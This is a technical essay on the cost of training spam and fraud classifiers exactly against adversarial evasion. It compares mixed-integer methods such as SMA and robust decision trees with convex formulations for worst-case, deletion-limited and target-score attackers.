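The figure of 10 to 30 features comes from SMA's designers, who gave it while arguing for a replacement. In the introduction to their 2016 paper, Li and colleagues wrote that SMA can solve instances with "only 10-30 features". They repeated that range when they introduced RAD, but gave it as 15 to 30 in their conclusion. In 2018, Li and Vorobeychik wrote that SMA "scales only to dozens of features". They had been more confident in 2014, when they claimed that clustering and constraint generation let SMA scale to "realistic problem instances".

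### The evidence for 10 to 30

In the 2016 paper, Li and colleagues used SMA in only one experiment, which compared it with RAD and an ordinary support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) on Enron emails with 30 binary features. One chart shows how well each method separated spam from other email at several levels of attack cost, and another shows each method's average running time. They conclude that RAD is much more scalable, but they give no running times in the text. They also don't name the solver or the computer, or say whether the solver proved its solutions optimal or reached a time limit.

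The attacks in this experiment were simple. An attacker who changed $k$ words paid

$$c = \exp\big(\lambda\sqrt{k+1}\big)$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes changes more expensive. With $\lambda = 1$, the first change adds about 1.4 to the cost, and changing all 30 words adds about 259. Because the cost depends only on how many words change, the best attack with $k$ changes always uses the $k$ largest gains. Without clustering, an attacker therefore has only 31 options to compare, from no changes to 30. An exact attack takes almost no time, so the slow part was almost certainly the mixed-integer program.

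A comparison at one size can't show how the running time grows. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik plotted SMA's running time against the number of clusters, not the number of features. They also tested SMA's error rate at several feature counts, but they told a NeurIPS reviewer that those tests covered a much narrower range than their experiments with ordinary filters, which went up to 1,000 features.

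The reported range ends at 30, which is also the size of the 2016 experiment, so 30 may be the largest size that Li and colleagues tried. They also had a reason to stress SMA's weaknesses, because they were proposing a faster method. But nobody knew SMA's code better, and the 2018 paper gives a similar limit even though it presents both methods as contributions. I would read the figure as a few dozen features at most, with this group's data and program, and put little weight on the difference between 10 and 15.

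The reported limit is for SMA with clustering and constraint generation rather than the complete program, so exact training against cost-minimising attackers, at least in this form, has probably handled fewer features.

### What a faster solver would buy

Solvers and computers have improved since 2016, but how much this raises the limit depends on how SMA's running time grows with $n$. If each extra feature doubles the running time, a solver that is $S$ times faster can handle $\log_2 S$ more features in the same time. A thousandfold speed-up would therefore add about ten features, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and raise the range from 10 to 30 features to 20 to 40.

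Other growth rates give very different answers. Suppose SMA can just manage 30 features today:

| How the running time grows | Features after a thousandfold speed-up | Features after a millionfold speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| in proportion to $n^3$ | 300 | 3,000 |
| 10% more for each feature | 102 | 174 |
| doubles with each feature | about 40 | about 50 |
| in proportion to $2^{n^2}$ | 30 | 30 |

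The last row is for a solver that has to visit a fixed share of the regions of weight space. The maximum number of regions grows almost as fast as $2^{n^2}$, so going from 30 to 31 features would multiply the solver's work by $2^{61}$. Even a millionfold speed-up wouldn't let it handle one more feature in the same time.

The complete program belongs in the third row or below, because its list of emails doubles with each added feature. To handle the 2,000 features of the larger Enron experiments through speed alone, it would have to run $2^{1970}$ times faster, a number with 594 digits.

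It is harder to estimate how many features the shortened program can handle, because nobody can predict from the formulation how many rounds it needs or how many branches the solver discards. Repeating the 2016 comparison at 20, 30, 40 and 50 features with a current solver would largely settle this. Better values of $M$ and fewer unnecessary variables might help as much as a faster solver.

### Robust decision trees

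Exact robust training of decision trees runs into a different limit. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) introduced ROCT, a set of methods that search for the single tree of a given depth that makes the fewest errors under a worst-case attack. In a tree of depth $d$, an input goes through at most $d$ tests before reaching a leaf, which assigns the label. The whole tree has up to $2^d - 1$ tests and $2^d$ leaves.

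The attacker in ROCT can move each feature up or down by a fixed amount, independently of the others. These limits form a box around each training example. All the inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label, so the attacker's only real choice is which leaf to reach. If any leaf within reach has the wrong label, the example counts as an error:

$$\min_{\text{tree}} \; \sum_i \big[\text{some leaf that example } i \text{ can reach has the wrong label}\big]$$

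The bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The attacker's maximisation has disappeared, and an ordinary minimisation remains.

ROCT turns this into a mixed-integer program with yes-or-no variables for the following choices and facts:

- which feature each question tests
- whether example $i$ can go left at question $m$, and whether it can go right
- which label each leaf assigns
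- whether example $i$ counts as an error.

Without an attacker, an example goes either left or right at each split in the tree. If an attacker could send it either way, the program follows both paths. For each example and leaf, one constraint forces the program to count an error if the example can reach the leaf and the leaf's label is wrong for that example.

For example, a tree for the three-word training set from earlier could have a single split, labelling an email benign if it contains "meeting" and malicious otherwise. If spammers can change "free" and "prize" but not "meeting", both spam emails can reach only the malicious leaf, and the tree makes no errors. If spammers can also add "meeting", both can reach the benign leaf, and the tree makes two errors.

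This is much simpler than SMA, which needs constraints to stop the solver from assigning the attacker a convenient email. Part of the reason is that ROCT uses the 0-1 loss, which counts errors and ignores how far past the boundary an input lands. Under that loss, a cost-minimising spammer does as much damage as a worst-case spammer with the same budget, because each causes an error whenever an evasion within that budget exists. A linear filter trained on the 0-1 loss would also need no variables for the attackers' choices, but it would still need a list of possible emails. Trees shorten that list by replacing $2^n$ emails with $2^d$ leaves.

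Vos and Verwer use this result to argue that robust training isn't necessarily much harder than ordinary training. Their argument is good for single trees, because training an optimal tree is already NP-hard without an attacker, and checking a tree against every attack only means checking its leaves. Adding an attacker therefore doesn't move the problem to a higher complexity class. The argument doesn't extend to ensembles of trees, where finding an attack is itself NP-complete.

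### What limits exact trees

The number of features has only a modest effect on the size of ROCT's program. With $N$ examples, $n$ features and depth $d$, and with a continuous variable for the threshold in each question, the yes-or-no variables number

$$(2^d - 1)(n + 2N) + 2^d + N$$

For 1,000 examples with binary features, this gives:

| Features | Depth | Yes-or-no variables | Upper limit on the number of trees |
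| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 2 | 7,094 | 432,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 13,004 | 128 billion |
| 30 | 4 | 31,466 | about $10^{27}$ |
| 2,000 | 4 | 61,016 | about $2 \times 10^{54}$ |

Going from 30 to 2,000 features less than doubles the number of variables. With 30 binary features and a depth of 2, a computer can test all 432,000 trees on every example without a solver. Extra depth adds far more difficulty, since each level roughly doubles the number of questions and squares the number of possible trees.

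Vos and Verwer tested ROCT on eight datasets, using the commercial solver Gurobi 9 for the mixed-integer versions. They proved depth-2 trees optimal on six datasets but not on the other two, even though such trees have at most three questions. Continuous features make the search harder than the table suggests, because the solver must also choose each threshold.

They tried six versions of the method. Two of them express the problem as maximum satisfiability, in which a solver must satisfy a set of hard logical conditions and as many soft ones as possible. Each soft condition is that one example is free of errors. One of these two versions starts with a poor tree and keeps improving it. The other starts by requiring zero errors and relaxes that requirement until a tree can meet it. The best results came from the mixed-integer solver when it started from a tree built by GROOT, their earlier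 greedy method.

Greedy methods choose one question at a time and never revisit the choice. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which reviews this field, the standard greedy methods can produce trees that perform arbitrarily badly. But Vos and Verwer found that existing greedy methods for robust trees came close to the optimum on their data. This is encouraging for approximate training, but one can measure the distance to the optimum only where an exact method finishes. Those problems are small, and a greedy method has fewer opportunities to go wrong with three questions than with sixty.

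A depth-2 tree is also too shallow to stop a spammer who can change any two words. Each path tests at most two features, so the spammer can reach every leaf. If any leaf is labelled benign, all the spam can get through, so the only tree that stops it is one that blocks every email. Against spammers who can change five words, a useful tree needs a depth of at least 6. At that depth, with 1,000 emails and 30 features, ROCT's program would have about 129,000 yes-or-no variables and up to $10^{112}$ possible trees.

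This problem is hard to see in ROCT's attack model because a box limits the change to each feature separately but doesn't limit the total change. With binary features, the box only determines which words the spammer can change. A limit on the total should be easy to add, since the total change needed to reach a leaf depends only on the changes along one path, but the depth-2 results give little evidence of how exact training would perform against an attacker with that limit.

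A tree that is optimal under one definition of robustness may not be optimal under another. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) compares its own exact formulation with one that requires a tree to keep the same prediction for an example under every permitted change. In a small example with one feature, the stricter requirement produces a tree that misclassifies three points, more than the tree produced by the paper's own formulation.

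*Coevolutionary Algorithm for Building Robust Decision Trees under Minimax Regret* (2023) raises a different objection, that worst-case accuracy no longer separates good trees from bad ones when the attacker is strong enough to make every tree perform poorly. It proposes minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the gap between a tree's performance on altered data and that of the best tree for the same data. If the best tree reaches 60% accuracy on an altered dataset, a tree that reaches 58% has a regret of two percentage points. The method evolves a population of trees against a population of attacks. This heuristic avoids the depth limit, but it doesn't prove that the resulting tree is optimal.

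### A limit on every classifier

Vos and Verwer also give a way to calculate how much accuracy any classifier must lose under attack, without training one. Suppose a spam email and a benign email can both be altered into the same third email. The classifier gives that third email a single label, so it must be wrong about one of the two. If the training set contains several such pairs and no email belongs to more than one, every pair causes at least one error. Finding the largest number of separate pairs is a maximum bipartite matching problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

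In the spam model only the spammers alter their emails, so a pair consists of a spam email and a benign email that the spammer can copy within the budget. In the three-word example with a budget of 2, the sender of 100 can copy the benign email 001, and the sender of 110 can copy 011, each with two changes. The two pairs share no emails, so every classifier makes at least two errors, whether or not it is linear and whatever its threshold. The earlier proof of the same limit worked only for linear filters with a threshold of zero.

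With a budget of 1, neither spammer can copy a benign email, so the bound is 0. But the best linear filter has an adversarial risk of 1, so the bound can be below the lowest risk that a particular type of classifier can achieve.

The number of features is hardly an obstacle here. In the Enron training sets, pairing each of the 1,586 spam emails with each of the 1,586 benign ones gives about 2.5 million pairs. Checking 2,000 features for each pair takes 5 billion simple comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds. But the bound is weak for small budgets. It will often be close to 0, because real spam rarely comes within a few words of a real benign email when there are thousands of features to compare.

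### Networks with binary units

The computation needed to train a binarised network exactly would grow with the number of units and training examples. Khalil and colleagues' exact attack needed one yes-or-no variable per hidden unit, because it concerned a single input and the weights were fixed. During training, a unit may be on for one example and off for another, so a comparable program needs a variable for each unit and each example. A network with 200 hidden units and 1,000 training examples would need 200,000 of these variables, even without modelling attacks.

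Robust training would add another 200 variables for every altered input the program has to consider. Each input feature also adds an unknown weight for every unit in the first layer, so 784 pixels and a first layer of 100 units give 78,400 weights. This number grows only linearly with the number of features. The exponential growth comes from the attacks, as it does in SMA, unless one can summarise them as a tree's leaves do.

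### Keeping only 30 features

Keeping only the 30 best words would make exact training feasible with SMA, but it would also make the filter easier to evade. An email with none of the monitored words always gets through Li and Vorobeychik's filter, so a spammer never has to delete more than the monitored words in the email. If a typical spam email contains a tenth of the monitored words, evading a filter with 30 features takes at most three deletions, while evading one with 2,000 could take up to 200.

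If spammers can change up to five words, even exact training can't find weights that let a 30-word filter catch a spam email containing five or fewer of those 30 words. A longer list raises the limit on how robust the filter can be, but it doesn't guarantee a more robust filter, because training may still put most of the weight on a few words.

Substitutes make a short list even weaker. As one NeurIPS reviewer pointed out, the fewer features a filter keeps, the more likely it is to have dropped a substitute for one that it kept. Suppose the filter keeps $n$ words chosen at random from a pool of 3,000, and one of them has a single substitute in the pool. The probability that the filter has dropped the substitute is

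$$\frac{3000 - n}{2999}$$

The probability that a given substitute is missing from the filter's list is 99% for a list of 30 words and 67% for 1,000. If the word has three substitutes, the probability that at least one is missing is still 96% with 1,000 words. Real filters don't use randomly chosen words, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but even a fairly long list probably leaves plenty of gaps.

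### The 2014 experiments on feature reduction

Li and Vorobeychik tested the effect of shorter lists on three datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Features available | Features used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enron | 3,172 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam | 1,158 | 289 | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 | 119 | 200 | 5 to 200 |

(In 2018, Li and Vorobeychik described their UCI data as 4,601 emails, so theirs seems to be a different dataset.) They trained naive Bayes filters, neural networks and two kinds of support vector machine, and attacked each one with a generalised version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm. Unlike the attackers in the SMA comparison, these attackers could send unlimited test emails.

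Statistical theory usually splits a classifier's error into a part due to overly simple rules and a part due to overfitting. Using fewer features reduces overfitting. Li and Vorobeychik argue that evasion adds a third source of error, and that using fewer features increases it. This would explain why their filters tended to need more features under attack. They also found that evasion could account for most of the error when much of the traffic was malicious, and that substitutes made the increase larger.

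The NeurIPS reviewer who couldn't see the shift in most of the plots also asked whether this additional source of error exists at all. Li and Vorobeychik replied that in many cases the error under attack was several times as high as the ordinary error, and the reviewer had agreed that heavy malicious traffic would obviously cause a lot of errors. I think the existence of evasion error isn't really in doubt, but it is uncertain whether adding features reduces it.

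The size of the test sets partly supports the reviewer's doubt. The five UCI test sets contain 595 examples in total. If the true error rate is 10%, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 1.2 percentage points. On a nearly flat curve, a dip of that size can move the apparent best number of features a long way. The Enron test sets are larger, but at an error rate of 5%, chance still typically moves the measured rate on 2,000 emails by about half a percentage point.

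Another NeurIPS reviewer noticed that allowing substitutes didn't seem to make the attacks much more damaging. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the main plots allowed only one- or two-letter changes, and that larger sets of substitutes had a stronger effect. The difference was usually largest for an attack budget of 5, because attacks with a much smaller budget fail even with substitutes, and attacks with a much larger one succeed without them.

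SMA itself provides some independent evidence. Because of its regularisation term, the number of non-zero weights indicates how many features are worth using. Li and Vorobeychik found that this number rose on the Ling-spam data as attackers could send more test emails, and they report the same trend on the other datasets. SMA, which takes the attacker into account, therefore used more features against a stronger attacker. However, these results cover only the small range of feature counts that SMA can handle, so the trend may not continue up to hundreds or thousands.

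The most useful experiment would test a filter trained exactly on 30 features and one trained approximately on 2,000 against the same spammers. The spammers should incur a penalty for every word they change, whether or not the filter monitors it. Li and colleagues ran experiments at both sizes, but used SMA only at the smaller one. Their results show how much exact training gains or loses at 30 features, but not whether 30 features are enough.

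### Choosing features that are expensive to change

The 2014 experiments ranked features only by how well they separate spam from other email. A ranking that also considers the attacker could produce a very different short list. Take three features with invented numbers, and spammers with a budget of 2:

| Feature | Share of spam | Share of other email | Difference | Price of changing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
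| "prize" | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 1 |
| "free" | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 1 |
| link to a payment page | 45% | 15% | 30 points | 10 |

Ranking by difference selects "prize" and "free". Every spammer can delete both, so a filter that uses only these two words catches nothing unless it also blocks emails with neither. The link is a weaker signal, but a spammer who needs it can't remove it. A filter that blocks emails with the link catches 45% of the spam both before and after the attack, but it also blocks 15% of the other email.

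Researchers sometimes call features like the link conserved features, because the attacker has to keep them for the attack to work. Li and Vorobeychik also cite a 2015 method by Zhang and colleagues that selects features for security against evasion as well as for accuracy. A short list of features can therefore still be hard to evade. The difficulty is knowing how easily an attacker could change each feature. It is hard to name a word that no spammer could replace, whereas malicious software usually can't do without the code that does the damage.

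If changing any single feature on the list would exceed the attacker's budget, the attacker can't alter anything the classifier measures. The adversarial risk then equals the ordinary risk, so ordinary training minimises it without SMA or any other special method.

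## When exact minimisation works with many features

Exact training can also work with thousands of features that attackers can change, as long as the attackers' responses depend on the weights in a simple way. The best-understood case is a linear classifier with a worst-case attacker.

### Convexity under a worst-case attacker

As before, $A(x)$ is the set of emails that the sender of $x$ can afford to send. The worst-case loss on that email is

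$$F(w) = \max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(w \cdot x', y)$$

For a fixed $x'$, the hinge loss is convex in $w$. This means that at any mixture of two filters $u$ and $v$, the loss is no higher than the same mixture of their two losses. The maximum $F$ is convex too. To prove it, take any $\theta$ between 0 and 1. For every $x'$ in $A(x)$,

$$\ell\big((\theta u + (1-\theta)v)\cdot x', y\big) \le \theta\,\ell(u \cdot x', y) + (1-\theta)\,\ell(v \cdot x', y) \le \theta F(u) + (1-\theta)F(v)$$

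The first inequality holds because the hinge loss is convex, and the second because no single loss exceeds the maximum. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $x'$, so it also bounds the maximum loss over $x'$, which is $F$ at the mixture. The sum of these maximum losses over all emails, plus the regularisation term, is also convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so a suitable descent method reaches the global minimum.

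The proof does not depend on the number of features. The set $A(x)$ can contain all $2^n$ emails, and the attack costs can have any form, including the one with substitutes. The only requirement is that $A(x)$ stays the same for every $w$. Cost-minimising spammers violate this requirement because they choose among the emails that get past the current filter, and those emails change with $w$. In the earlier two-word example, where the attacker's response jumped, the total loss was 2 at $t = -0.10$, 2 at $t = 0$ and 1.10 at $t = 0.10$. This loss is not convex, because a convex function with those end values could be at most 1.55 at $t = 0$.

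Assuming a worst-case attacker removes the jump, but it can also leave a good filter with no lower risk than a useless one. In the three-word example with a budget of 2, each spammer can turn their email into a copy of one of the benign emails. The benign email and its copy have the same score $s$, so their hinge losses, $\max(0, 1-s)$ and $\max(0, 1+s)$, add up to at least 2. With two such pairs, no weights can bring the total below 4. The filter $(2, 0, -1)$ achieves 4, but so does the filter with all weights equal to 0, which lets every email through. With any regularisation, the all-zero filter is the only optimum. Against cost-minimising spammers with the same budget, the all-zero filter has a risk of 4, while $(2, 0, -1)$ has a risk of 2.

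Convexity alone is also not enough, because each step of the search needs the value of $F$, and computing it requires finding the worst attack. For a linear filter with equal costs, the learner can find the worst attack by sorting the gains. With an arbitrary cost function, the learner may have to try every email, which is slow but possible with 30 features and infeasible with 2,000.

### Changes limited by a norm

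Now suppose the attacker can add any vector $d$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the features. An example's margin is $y\,w \cdot x$, the score with its sign adjusted so that positive values are correct. As in the earlier formula for the lowest score within reach, the attack can lower the margin by up to $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert^*$, because the dual norm $\lVert w \rVert^*$ is by definition the largest value of $w \cdot d$ over vectors of length at most 1. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore

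$$\max_{\lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w \cdot (x + d)\big) = \max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w \cdot x + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert^*\big)$$

Every attacked example loses the same amount of margin. For $w = (2, 1, -2)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that amount is 0.5 if $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each feature separately, 0.3 if it limits the Euclidean length of the change, and 0.2 if it limits the sum of the absolute changes.

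*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) gives a formula for the attack, for any norm and for both the hinge and logistic losses. When each feature has a separate limit, the attacker moves every feature that has a non-zero weight by the full $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss. In regression with a squared loss, the attacker pushes the prediction further from the true value. Maurya and colleagues insert these formulas into ordinary gradient descent and recompute the attack at every step, which adds little computation to training.

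But simple gradient methods converge slowly here because the dual norm often has kinks. The sum of absolute weights, for example, has a kink wherever a weight is 0. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, avoid this problem by replacing $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert^*$ in the loss with a new variable that must be at least as large. If the loss is smooth, as the logistic loss is, this makes the objective smooth and leaves kinks only in the constraint. After each gradient step, the solver moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint, which takes about as long as sorting the weights.

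The gain in speed is large if one needs an accurate solution:

| Method | Guaranteed error after $k$ steps, up to a constant | Extra steps needed for a hundredfold smaller error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gradient descent on the loss with kinks | $1/\sqrt{k}$ | 10,000 times as many |
| gradient descent on the smooth version | $1/k$ | 100 times as many |
| the same with momentum | $1/k^2$ | 10 times as many |

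For regression, Ribeiro and colleagues instead solve a sequence of weighted least-squares problems. They used this method to predict a trait of 504 wheat lines from whole-genome data. It finished in less than 5 minutes, while CVXPY, a general-purpose tool for convex problems, had not converged after a day. Their timing chart covers smaller selections of the genetic data and has a scale from 100 to 100,000 parameters.

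The wheat experiment is evidence about speed but not about security, because nobody was attacking the data. Ribeiro and colleagues used the attack radius to prevent overfitting, and the resulting model was about as accurate as the lasso, a standard method for selecting features.

These results depend mostly on the norm limit, which fits binary features badly. With a limit of 3 on the total change, the formula lowers the score of the email with "free" and "prize" by 6 under the filter $(2, 1, -2)$, as if the spammer could delete "free" three times. Three real changes can lower it by at most 5. A norm also counts replacing "money" with "cash" as two changes, so it can't model spammers who swap words freely.

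### A limit on the number of changed words

A limit of $k$ changed words suits binary features better. One could write a separate constraint for every permitted attack on every spam email, but the list soon becomes too long. With 30 features and $k = 5$, a spammer has

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{30}{i} = 174{,}437$$

options, including no change. With 2,000 features there are about 266 trillion.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, found a way to do without the list. They considered an attacker who deletes features by setting them to 0, but the same argument covers adding words to spam. As before, let $g_j$ be the gain from changing word $j$, meaning the amount by which the change lowers the score. The largest total reduction from $k$ changes is

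$$S = \max \sum_j g_j d_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j d_j \le k, \quad 0 \le d_j \le 1$$

The fractional changes allowed in this version don't help the attacker. All changes count equally toward the limit, so the attacker still does best by making the $k$ most useful ones in full.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value that bounds the first from the other side. Here the dual is

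$$S = \min\; kz + \sum_j v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad z + v_j \ge g_j, \quad z \ge 0, \quad v_j \ge 0$$

No attack can exceed the dual's value. Each gain $g_j$ is at most $z + v_j$, so the attack's total is at most $\sum_j (z + v_j)d_j$. Since the $d_j$ add up to at most $k$ and none is above 1, this is at most $kz + \sum_j v_j$. The best attack reaches this bound if $z$ is the $k$-th largest gain (or 0 if that gain is negative) and each $v_j$ is the amount by which $g_j$ exceeds $z$ (or 0 if it doesn't). For the gains 7, 5, 5 and 2 from the earlier knapsack example and $k = 2$, the best attack's total is $7 + 5 = 12$. The dual solution is $z = 5$ with $v_1 = 2$ and the other $v_j$ equal to 0, which gives $2 \times 5 + 2 = 12$.

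The dual is useful because it is a minimisation. The learner is also minimising, so one solver can choose $w$, $z$ and the $v_j$ together:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{\text{spam}} \max\big(0,\; 1 - w \cdot x_i + kz_i + \textstyle\sum_j v_{ij}\big) + \text{benign losses} + \text{regularisation}$$

The gains depend linearly on the weights, so the constraints $z_i + v_{ij} \ge g_{ij}$ are linear even though the weights are unknown. The program no longer contains the attacker's choices $d_j$ or the products of choices and weights that made SMA so large. Each spam email needs $n + 1$ extra variables, which is 31 with 30 features. With 2,000 features and the 1,586 spam emails of an Enron training set, there are about 3.2 million extra variables. The program is big, but it has no yes-or-no variables, so the solver never has to branch.

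Globerson and Roweis used a squared regularisation term, which makes the problem a quadratic program that is still convex and solvable in polynomial time. In 2006 they considered it feasible for around 1,000 examples with 1,000 features. Their own spam experiments were smaller, using two datasets with 57 and 185 features and only 50 training emails each. Their filter made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine when features were missing, but after about 20 deletions on the second dataset, neither did better than always guessing the more common class. The spam experiments followed the setup of their digit experiments, in which they deleted features at random, so the results are weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a deliberate attack.

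Globerson and Roweis also describe a variant that shows why convexity isn't enough to make exact minimisation tractable. In this variant, the attacker must delete the same $K$ features from every email. This attacker is weaker, and the worst-case loss is still a maximum of convex functions. But the best deletion for one email may be a poor one for another, so sorting no longer finds the worst attack. They saw no way to compute it except by trying every set of $K$ features, which was often infeasible because they needed $K$ to be around 10 in many cases.

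Choosing the best $K$ features for a filter to keep, by contrast, means taking a minimum over sets of features. A minimum of convex functions is generally not convex, so selecting the best 30 words exactly can be harder than training a filter that withstands the deletion of any 30.

### Unequal prices

Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, extend the deletion model by giving each feature its own value and letting the attacker delete any set of features whose total value stays within a limit. They replace an exponentially long list with a linear program whose size is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. This program allows fractional deletions, which can help the attacker.

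The knapsack example shows the size of the error. Its four changes lower the score by 7, 5, 5 and 2 and use 5, 4, 4 and 3 units of the spammer's budget. With a budget of 8, the spammer can lower the score by at most 10, by deleting "prize" and "winner". With fractional changes, the spammer could delete "free" and three quarters of "prize", lowering the score by 10.75, so the learner prepares for an attack slightly stronger than any real one.

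Dekel and colleagues prove that an optimal fractional attack needs at most one fractional feature, which limits the error. If every value is 0 or 1, their program is exact. Otherwise, for inputs of length at most 1, its minimum average loss exceeds the true minimum by at most $C$, the largest absolute weight they permit. This guarantee is weak unless $C$ is well below 1, because a filter with all weights equal to 0 has an average loss only slightly above 1 when the attack budget is small.

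The limit on individual weights also matters because SMA's regularisation term favours filters that use few words, and Dekel and colleagues argue that such filters are easier to attack. They illustrate this with 1,000 examples that have 20 ordinary features and two more that copy the label. They flipped a fifth of the labels at random, so the best possible error rate without the two copies was about 20%. An ordinary support vector machine relied almost entirely on the copies, and its error rate rose from 0 to 48% when both were missing. Their own classifier, trained to withstand that loss, had an error rate of 22%.

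A specialised solver takes time proportional to the number of examples times the square of the number of features. On pairs of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, it needed a server with 16 GB of memory, because it keeps the whole program in memory. Dekel and colleagues therefore also offer a method that reads one example at a time, attacks it, and adjusts the weights. It needs far less memory, but its guarantee weakens as $n$ grows. Its average loss while learning can exceed that of the best fixed filter by up to

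$$C\sqrt{\frac{2(n+1)}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of examples. With 2,000 features and 3,172 emails, this comes to about $1.1C$. Thousands of features are feasible for this method too, but it no longer offers a useful proof that the result is close to optimal.

In both deletion models, the attacker chooses which features to delete, within a fixed budget. These models cover a spammer who deletes incriminating words, and the extension to additions covers one who pads an email with innocent words. Even with the extension, the models leave out free substitutes, and they represent a spammer who makes as few changes as necessary as one who uses the whole budget.

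### Attackers with a target score

A worst-case attacker isn't the only kind that exact methods can handle. In the Stackelberg prediction game with squared loss, which Bishop and colleagues studied in 2020, each attacker has a target score $z$ and pays for changes according to the square of their length:

$$\min_{x'} \; (w \cdot x' - z)^2 + \gamma \lVert x' - x \rVert^2$$

A larger $\gamma$ penalises changes to the input more heavily. The learner minimises the squared error between the altered input's score and $y$. The attacker's target $z$ can be any number, so the attacker's aim needn't be the opposite of the learner's.

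The attacker's best response follows from setting the derivative to zero. If the original score is $s = w \cdot x$, the score after the attack is

$$\frac{\gamma s + \lVert w \rVert^2 z}{\gamma + \lVert w \rVert^2}$$

This is a weighted average of the original score and the target. Suppose a spam email scores 1, the spammer's target is −1, and both $\gamma$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ are 1. The altered email then scores 0. Doubling every weight raises the original score to 2 but lowers the altered score to −0.4, because with larger weights each change to the email moves the score further. The spammer's response varies smoothly with the weights, so the loss has no jumps.

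The learner's problem is still not convex, since $\lVert w \rVert^2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A change of variables removes the fraction. Let $\alpha = \lVert w \rVert^2 / \gamma$ and define

$$p = \frac{2w}{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1 + \alpha)}, \qquad q = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + 1}$$

The altered score becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{2}\, x \cdot p + \frac{1 + q}{2}\, z$$

which is linear in $p$ and $q$. The definitions also imply that $\lVert p \rVert^2 + q^2 = 1$, so the learner only has to solve a least-squares problem on the surface of a sphere. A sphere isn't a convex set, but minimising one quadratic function on it is among the few non-convex problems that efficient algorithms solve globally. The point with $q = 1$ and $p = 0$ needs special care, because it corresponds to infinitely large weights.

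Researchers reached this form in stages. The first method used bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing the minimum value. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) replaces bisection with a single semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknowns form a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. It then reduces that program to a second-order cone program, a kind of convex problem that takes less computation to solve. The reduction requires a spectral decomposition, which finds all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a large matrix. For a filter with 290,000 features, like Lowd and Meek's, a matrix with one row and one column per feature would have about 84 billion entries.

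*Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) introduces the version on the sphere, which avoids the decomposition. Apart from logarithmic factors, the time to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum is proportional to $N/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $N$ is the number of non-zero entries in the data. This is a big advantage for spam, because most emails contain few of the monitored words. If 3,172 emails each contain 100 of 2,000 words, $N$ is about 317,000, compared with 6.3 million entries in the full table. In experiments on real and synthetic data, the spherical version was significantly faster than the cone program.

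The quadratic objective makes exact minimisation possible, but it assumes that spammers behave strangely. The optimal attack changes every feature with a non-zero weight by some fraction, so the spammer might delete a third of "free" and add a tenth of "meeting". Such changes are impossible with binary features. The model also excludes spammers who give up when evasion takes too much effort, or who stop as soon as they pass the filter. These spammers cause the jumps in Li and Vorobeychik's model.

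### Randomised classifiers

Roussillon and Loiseau, in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, drop the restriction to linear classifiers. Their defender can use any rule that labels each possible input, and can pick among these rules at random. With 30 binary features there are $2^{30}$ inputs and therefore $2^{2^{30}}$ deterministic rules, but the optimal randomised rule depends on only $m$ numbers, where $m$ is the number of attacker types.

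An attacker of type $i$ who sends input $v$ gains $U_i(v)$ if it gets through and loses $D_i(v)$ if the defender catches it. The attacker's gain is the defender's loss, and the defender also pays for false alarms. Only the probability $\pi(v)$ of flagging each input matters, however the defender produces it. Suppose the defender wants to hold type $i$ to an expected gain of at most $G_i$. Then every input must satisfy

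$$(1 - \pi(v))\,U_i(v) - \pi(v)\,D_i(v) \le G_i$$

Flagging more than necessary only adds false alarms, so the best choice is the lowest probability that satisfies this condition for every type:

$$\pi_G(v) = \max\left(0,\; \max_i \frac{U_i(v) - G_i}{U_i(v) + D_i(v)}\right)$$

This probability is a maximum of linear functions of the $G_i$, so both it and the defender's expected cost are convex in the $G_i$. The defender can estimate that cost from a sample and minimise it with a linear program whose size depends on the sample. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the probability of finding an exact optimum approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows, though the rate depends on the problem and may be very low.

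Their example uses 284,807 card transactions, 0.172% of them fraudulent. A fraudster gains the amount $A$ if the transaction goes through and nothing otherwise, so the formula becomes $\pi_G = \max(0, 1 - G/A)$. If $G$ is €70, the bank flags a €700 transaction with probability 0.9 and a €100 transaction with probability 0.3, so the fraudster's expected gain is €70 in both cases.

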